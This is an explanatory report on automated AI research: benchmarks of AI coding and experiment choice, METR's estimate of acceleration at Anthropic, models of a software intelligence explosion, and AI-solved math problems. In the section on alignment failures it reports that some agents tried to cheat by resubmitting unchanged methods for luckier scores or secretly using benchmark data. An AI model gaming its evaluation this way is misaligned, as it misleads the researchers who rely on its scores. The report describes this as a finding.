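Automated AI research, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of improving AI systems, also aims to find new results. The work includes writing code, running experiments, choosing which experiments to run and judging which ideas are worth pursuing. AI systems now write most of the code at some leading companies, but they did little better than guessing in a recent test of their ability to judge research proposals.

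### Writing code and running experiments

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its production codebase, up from a few percent before early 2025. These figures come from a company paper that Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake* summarises. A typical engineer was adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement", and the amount of code is a poor measure of research. AI-written code may be longer than necessary, and some of it does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before.

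RE-Bench made a fairer comparison in 2024 by giving human experts and AI agents the same machine-learning research tasks and the same amount of time. The agents did better than the experts when both had two hours. The experts gained more from additional hours, and the agents' progress flattened sooner.

Agents have become better at using long time budgets, although later tests use different tasks and so can't show exactly how much of this gap has closed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models research problems with a budget of 40 hours on one GPU. With GPT-5, 21% of runs still improved their result after 30 hours, compared with 43% with the newer Claude Fable 5.1. Older models, such as o1, often did little more than adjust the settings of their first working solution. With the full 40 hours, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the best human attempts on average.

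Agents did much worse on a problem that people had worked on for a long time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's "expenditure horizon", which is roughly the amount of spending at which the agent becomes more expensive than people. METR applied this measure to NanoGPT, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that the best agents had horizons of a few thousand dollars, while the total human effort on the project was worth an estimated $250,000. Agents working alone had contributed very little to the project's progress. METR did not test any model newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so this gap may have narrowed too.

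### Choosing experiments

A researcher who codes well can still waste months on uninformative experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two agents so they could measure how well a model chooses experiments separately from how well it codes. The model under test describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The 24 human experts used the same coding agent with the same budget. At least two of them attempted each of the eight tasks, which included selecting text for pretraining and making a model resist adversarial prompts.

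The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares the GPU time that the best human attempt and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours

If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 2.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
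| GPT-4 | 0.03 | |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

The intervals are wide because there are few tasks and a model's multiplier often varies enormously between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single value. The best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before.

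The models' final scores have not accelerated in the same way. Relative to the experts' scores, and without accounting for GPU time, they doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two results are compatible because progress within a run tends to slow down. Suppose a score rises by 0.1 whenever GPU time doubles, and the expert finishes with 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that is 0.1 ahead throughout reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. Its multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 10% better. The recent models have therefore become much faster at reaching expert-level results, but their final scores have not risen at a similarly increasing pace.

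Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models' submissions contained new ideas. They had another model search the literature and classify 540 of the final submissions. Some used a standard recipe with adjusted settings, others combined published methods, and a few changed the structure of a published method. None contained an invented component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions didn't contain one either; 20% were adjusted recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications. Inventing something may be a bad use of 40 hours when combining known methods is enough to raise the score.

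The experts were still better at judging whether an improvement was real or due to chance. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could mistake chance variation for an improvement.

Models are also improving only slowly at predicting an experiment's result before it runs, a skill that would save GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Guessing that each score will match the previous experiment's gives an error of 0.608 on their scale, and random variation prevents any method from getting below about 0.211. The best models have closed half of this gap. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about 2030.

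All eight tasks are easy to score, usually in less than ten minutes, and each fits on a single GPU. Research at a leading company involves much larger experiments, often without a clear score. But the comparison may understate what agents can do for the same money, since an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 and an expert's attempt cost $9,123.

### Ten alignment failures with a reliable score

Agents can also devise the methods themselves when several benchmarks define success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

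For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the model. A separate program scored the result. Before starting its next attempt, the agent posted the result on a shared forum, so the agents could build on one another's best methods.

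Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score for one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so the agents couldn't do well by solving one benchmark and neglecting the others. For example, shares of 50%, 50% and 2% average 34%, but their geometric mean is only 17%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

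Scores rose on all ten failures. The top method for each also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. It was therefore essential to use a variety of measures, which made tricks that improve only one of them less useful.

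For a human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. This comparison favours the agents in several ways:

- The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but they couldn't try it out and revise it.
- On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved general ability and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat.
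- The agents' result was the best of about 150 methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates it. If all 150 were equally good and each measurement had a typical error of 3 points, the top one would still look about 8 points better than it was.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the lack of revision and the effect of picking the best score, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. An agent cost about $4 per hour, while the researchers received $150. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, though all the agents had read the same survey of human research.

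The agents' scores rose while the variety of their ideas stayed level or declined slightly, so they did not need to explore more widely to keep improving. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs because agents had tried to cheat, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score or by secretly using benchmark data.

The approach has also worked on a larger model. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the early version came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided problems where people can't easily tell whether a solution works, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal.

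### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton of Anthropic presented *TASTE*, a test in which a model chooses the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with expert labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, and two scored close to chance and one below it.

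The two rounds were only about three months apart, which is too short to show a plateau, since plateaus last years. The drop in scores may also be due to chance. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best result from August is at the edge of that range and was the highest of several, so even that model may have been guessing. A moderately low score in November could also be bad luck.

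The gap between models and people is much harder to explain by chance. A judge who agrees with the labels 77% of the time would score 60% or less on 92 pairs less than once in a thousand tests. The 77% is an estimate, but it would have to be a large overestimate for the gap to disappear.

Random mistakes in the labels can't explain it either. If the 77% is how often two experts agree, and their mistakes are independent, each expert would be right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A perfect judge would score 87% against such labels, and a model that scored 60% would be choosing the better proposal about 64% of the time, only four points more than its score.

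A bias that the experts share would be a more serious problem. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, TASTE compares models with expert preferences, not with how the research turned out. If experts favor proposals that resemble successful earlier work, a model could disagree with them and still be right. To find out whether the experts or the model chose better, researchers would have to carry out both proposals in many pairs, which would take a lot of time and money.

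Proposing good ideas is a different skill from recognising them. *rTaste* (2026) had models read a recent paper and propose small experiments based on it. Most of the experiments were sound, but they tended to test that paper's claims or extend it in ways that many researchers would think of, and few opened a new direction. Checking published claims is useful and costs only a few dollars per claim, but it doesn't require the skill of finding the next research question. There was no comparison with people, so it is unclear how much better human researchers would do.

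### Two laboratories, two answers

If AI is making research more productive, the companies that use it most should be progressing faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to test this. The team had access to internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

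METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. The public part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
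| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could be read as one jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes the acceleration clearer.

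METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in progress. If so, without AI's help, progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before. The faster pace alone doesn't show that AI was the cause, but METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

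Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. The bottleneck details are especially important because they would help show whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

Anthropic's own reports also show how uncertain these measurements are. The company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold in the public version of its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up just below twofold in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

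The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes from the public version that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low.

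In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu nevertheless called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

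The October report and the later remark can both be right. AI may contribute a lot without speeding up overall progress if other improvements are becoming harder to find. The two companies may also differ in how they use AI or measure progress. Both rely on indexes of benchmark scores, which don't show how much each researcher or AI system contributed.

These indexes may also become less informative. METR notes that more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks are saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a separate evaluation of public models, concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

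### Which parts have a quick, reliable measure

| Part of research | Measure of success | Quick? | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Tests, or the program's speed | Yes | Mostly, if the tests are thorough |
| Running an experiment | Whether it follows the description | Yes | Mostly, but small coding differences can change the result |
| Choosing experiments for a fixed problem | Score on hidden test data | Yes, for small experiments | Yes, if the score reflects the real goal |
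| Fixing a known alignment failure | Several benchmarks, including an unseen one | Yes | Fairly, with checks for cheating |
| Judging proposals | Agreement with experts | Yes | Unknown, since experts may share a bias |
| Judging proposals | How the research turns out | No | More so, but luck also plays a part |
| Speeding up a whole laboratory | Capability index over time | No | Weakly, because other causes also affect it |

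To test how models do research without a known measure of success, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data for four of their tasks and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so these figures probably understate how well the models would compare with people under equal conditions.

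In almost every run, the models built a substitute for the hidden test. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its own training data, but scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden test contained.

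## Could automated researchers end their own stalls?

Past stalls ended when someone found what was missing. If AI systems did the research, finding it might take weeks instead of years, because they can work faster than people and run in many copies. The stall might still last about as long as before if the missing piece were a faster computer or a new dataset. If the systems couldn't recognise the idea they needed, the stall might never end.

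### A simple model of a stall

Suppose a stall would last L years with human researchers. They spend a share f of that time waiting for hardware or data, and the rest thinking. If AI thinks s times as fast, the stall lasts

L × (f + (1 − f)/s)

years. With a stall of five years, half of it waiting, and AI that thinks ten times as fast, this gives 5 × (0.5 + 0.05) = 2.75 years. The model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured f for any of the historical stalls. The table shows how many years a five-year stall would last for other values.

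| Share of time spent waiting (f) | Thinking twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2.75 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 3.13 | 1.63 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 2.53 |
| 0.75 | 4.38 | 3.88 | 3.76 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 4.55 | 4.51 |

Suppose a stall would take human researchers five years to end. If ending it takes only thinking, AI that thinks 100 times as fast would end it in about 18 days. If half of the five years is spent waiting, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait, the stall would still last more than two and a half years, and going from 10 to 100 times as fast would save less than three months.

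The stalls on ARC-AGI-1 and in telephone speech recognition probably had very different values of f. A small network trained on one gaming GPU later solved many ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so researchers may have lacked ideas rather than equipment. In speech recognition, much of the delay came from a lack of hardware that could train deep networks.

Researchers can also shorten a stall by thinking of a way around a shortage. AlphaGo's developers had too few human games to train a value network, so they generated new ones by self-play. But thousands of automated researchers would compete for the same GPUs, which could prolong the stall.

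Running more copies also speeds up research less than proportionally, because the copies duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, represents this with an exponent λ below 1 on research effort. If λ is 0.5, for example, a hundred times as much effort makes progress only ten times as fast.

### The case for faster and faster progress

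Automated researchers might also keep getting faster, because their results would improve the next generation. The research organisation Forethought examines this feedback loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The paper assumes that AI can do every task in AI research and that hardware stays fixed, so all progress comes from better software.

Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computers used to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Forethought also estimated that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two.

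Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. In Forethought's example, one AI system writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. Each doubling lets the same hardware run twice as many systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates. If this pattern continued, progress would become infinite after eight months, although physical limits would stop it first.

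In general, the pace of progress depends on r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table shows how many days each successive doubling takes if the first takes a month.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
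|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 19 | 12 | 7.6 | 4.8 |

Even if r were 0.7, software would become 32 times as good in about ten months, so a slowdown could follow a period of very fast progress.

The evidence on r is mixed. Forethought cites central estimates by Epoch AI of 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, after allowing for gains these figures leave out, such as new capabilities.

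These estimates come from years when computing power was growing, and researchers could look for easy improvements at each new scale. With fixed hardware, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2, which allows for either outcome. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gain came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, which is a reason to take the lower end seriously. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also finds the evidence for accelerating returns suggestive but very uncertain, and proposes experiments to settle the question.

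### Are ideas becoming harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, makes the best-known case that new ideas take more and more research effort to find. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at its regular pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, automated researchers will need to do more and more work to maintain the same pace of progress.

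Progress can accelerate even when output per researcher falls. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 20 times over the same period, which is roughly five doublings for each doubling of research effort. Forethought gives a similar ratio, r, of between 5 and 7 for the price of computing. This high return did not start a feedback loop because better chips could not do chip research. Better AI software could start one if AI were able to do the software research.

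A high average return also doesn't prevent a long stall on one skill. Language models became generally more capable while their scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely moved. A similar stall would matter much more if the missing skill were essential to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models better technology as both letting the same hardware do more research and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks complement one another, more efficient AI is of limited use while people still have to do an essential part.

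### Can thinking replace experiments?

Sceptics also argue that AI researchers would run out of computing power for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested how easily research labour can replace computing power. They used a standard formula from economics:

research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)W^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

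K is the computing power for research, W is the amount of research work by people or AI, and γ is the weight of computing power. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, enough work can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, computing power eventually limits progress however much work is done.

The stall model above is the special case where σ is 0.5 and γ equals f. Other values of σ give very different results. This table shows how many years a stall would last if it would otherwise last five, with γ at 0.5 and computing power unchanged.

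| σ | 10 times the research work | 100 times the research work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.53 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| 2.58 | 1.09 | 0.14 |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how far the companies shifted towards computing power as it became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make a long stall for lack of computing power unlikely.

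They then measured computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. Computing power had become cheaper, but leading models had grown so much that each such experiment had become more expensive. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra research work achieves nothing without extra experiments.

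The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant in the version that makes experiments look indispensable.

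Forethought's main reply is that researchers don't need to run every experiment at full size. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and automated researchers could find bugs before a run starts or stop it once the result is clear. The economical experiments in TasteVal support part of this reply, but they were all small, and some methods show their benefit only at large scale.

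Training new models also takes time. Forethought suggests that if better methods made training 30 times as efficient, a company whose last run took two months could make the next one a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. Repeating this would make each generation faster to train, but each model would improve less than it could have, so training time could slow the feedback loop even if it didn't stop it.

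A company that overcomes one shortage may also run into another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour and computing power for experiments, training and running models as separate bottlenecks.

### When every copy misses the same idea

A thousand copies of a model aren't equivalent to a thousand independent researchers, because the copies can all miss the same idea. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of finding the missing idea, at least one would almost certainly find it. But if there is a 30% chance that the model would never propose the idea, the chance of success can't exceed 70%, however many copies try.

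Some earlier results fit this worry. Many more attempts did not help GPT-5 with the FrontierMath problems it had failed to solve, whereas the varied ARC-AGI-1 entries from 2020 together solved far more tasks than the winning entry did alone. A research group that relied on one model could lose that variety, although neither result measures how often copies of a model share a blind spot in AI research.

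Human researchers have blind spots too. Most computer vision researchers had turned away from convolutional networks before AlexNet. Companies could try to reduce automated researchers' blind spots by running different models together, giving copies different starting points or reserving some of the budget for unpopular ideas. A new model may also find what its predecessor missed, as later models did on FrontierMath, but this only helps if the company can still build a better model despite the stall.

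### AlphaEvolve and a 56-year-old record

AI has already ended some human stalls, including one in matrix multiplication, an operation neural networks use constantly. Multiplying two 2×2 grids of numbers the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method also works on two 4×4 grids if each is treated as four 2×2 grids. Using it twice then takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

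Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve reduced this to 48 for grids of complex numbers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, call this the first improvement in 56 years. The system improves computer programs in a loop:

1. People write a program that scores candidate solutions and usually supply a simple starting program for AlphaEvolve to improve.
2. A language model sees earlier programs with their scores and proposes changes to the code.
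3. AlphaEvolve runs the new program and scores it.
4. It stores the result in a database that favours good programs but also preserves variety, then repeats the process.

For the matrix problem, AlphaEvolve found the multiplication method by improving a program that searched for such methods. This required 15 successive changes to the code. One change added random noise to help the program explore, and another rewarded whole and half numbers so that the final method would be exact.

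Each time a program applies the method, it does about 2% fewer multiplications. For grids with 1,024 rows, it can apply the method five times, for a total reduction of about 10%. Human mathematicians then made the result more general. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) converted it into a method that needs only ordinary fractions. They also mention that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve, so the credit may not belong to AI alone.

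Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Google's own language models, but only by about 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. It can work only on problems whose solutions can be scored automatically.

### Famous open problems in 2026

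Later systems solved much harder problems, though people's contributions varied and are sometimes unclear.

| Problem | What people are known to have contributed |
|---|---|
| Cycle double cover conjecture, July | A prompt that told the model not to give up |
| Navier–Stokes equations, September | Earlier research, with a dispute over how much OpenAI used |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture, November | Undisclosed |
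| Linear programming, November | Undisclosed |
| Minimum spanning trees, November | Checking, simplifying and explaining the AI's ideas |

GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for more than half a century. In *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026), the mathematician Noga Alon calls the proof surprisingly short. This suggests that people had lacked an idea rather than equipment, so f would have been close to zero.

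The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI's solution to the prize problem shows that, in these equations, a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work for one agent. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, points out that human research had prepared the way. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, according to Live Science. The 88 hours therefore don't measure how long AI would have needed to end the stall without earlier human research.

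Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of trucks. The allowed plans form a many-sided shape, and the widely used simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that there is always a reasonably short route between any two corners. In November 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved it. The AI also found an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.

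In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading an open online collaboration that tried to settle the conjecture in 2010. Kalai led another in 2015–2016 on the sunflower conjecture, a problem about families of sets, which OpenAI's AI proved on the same day it disproved the Hirsch conjecture. Lack of human effort is therefore a poor explanation for these stalls. But in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI has not said how much computing time the Hirsch result took or how much its researchers guided the model.

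The human role is clearer for minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect a whole network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic algorithm that runs in time proportional to the size of the network. They write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

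A list of famous successes leaves out the failures, so it is weak evidence of how likely the next problem is to be solved. GPT-6 Astra settled only 3% of the open conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom had chosen in advance, though it might have settled more with larger budgets.

### Why research directions are harder to check

A proof can be correct even if nobody understands how the AI found it. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepts the Hirsch result without having read the proof, because Lean has checked it. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* explains that without such a check, an expert has to confirm the proof. Expert checking can itself become a bottleneck. OpenAI's model had produced well over a hundred papers by October 2026, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats the company's warning that some results without a Lean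 proof "could have issues".

Researchers can't use a proof checker to tell whether a research direction is promising. In speech recognition, for example, the winning approach would have looked unremarkable even to someone with a complete and accurate record of the early experiments with neural networks. Automated researchers could try many more directions than people could, but they would have to decide which ones deserved an expensive test. In the TASTE comparison of research proposals, models were worse than experts at this kind of judgement.

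AI may end stalls in the parts of AI research where results can be scored quickly, much as AlphaEvolve did in mathematics. The successes in mathematics are weaker evidence that AI could end a stall when doing so requires a new direction and a large training run to test it.

### What a stall would do to the forecasts

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather keep than the best possible team of human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

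Their main evidence is METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. They use it to calculate that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Under their earlier model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They combined several ways of estimating when the superhuman researcher will arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
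| Extending the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing research speed-up from each gain in capability | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods' agreement is only partly reassuring, because they all depend on recent trends continuing and several use related data from Anthropic. They could all be wrong if progress stalled. Lifland and colleagues put most weight on the latest evidence because it contradicted their model, but they had not yet worked out why the model was wrong.

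The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved quickly before. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an earlier milestone, AI that replaces human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August. By November, even Kokotajlo's timeline, the shortest in the group, had become much shorter.

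Even a short stall would make the new forecast wrong. Suppose the superhuman researcher would otherwise arrive in July 2027, but a stall that would have lasted a year at the old pace first holds up an essential skill. If AI still makes progress 1.7 times as fast, the stall lasts about seven months and delays the arrival to February 2028. A stall of three years at the old pace would delay it to about April 2029.

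These figures hold only if AI speeds up the stalled work as much as everything else. The delay could be longer if the missing skill is research judgement, where models have less reliable feedback. A shortage of computing power would also lengthen the delay. In their review of AI 2027, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training computation and human research staff to slow, so researchers may have to wait longer for resources than in the past.

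When a stall happens also matters. Before research is fully automated, people would still have to supply whatever the AI couldn't. Afterwards, far more automated researchers could work on the stall, and one caused by a missing idea might end within weeks, but one caused by missing hardware would still last until the hardware arrived.
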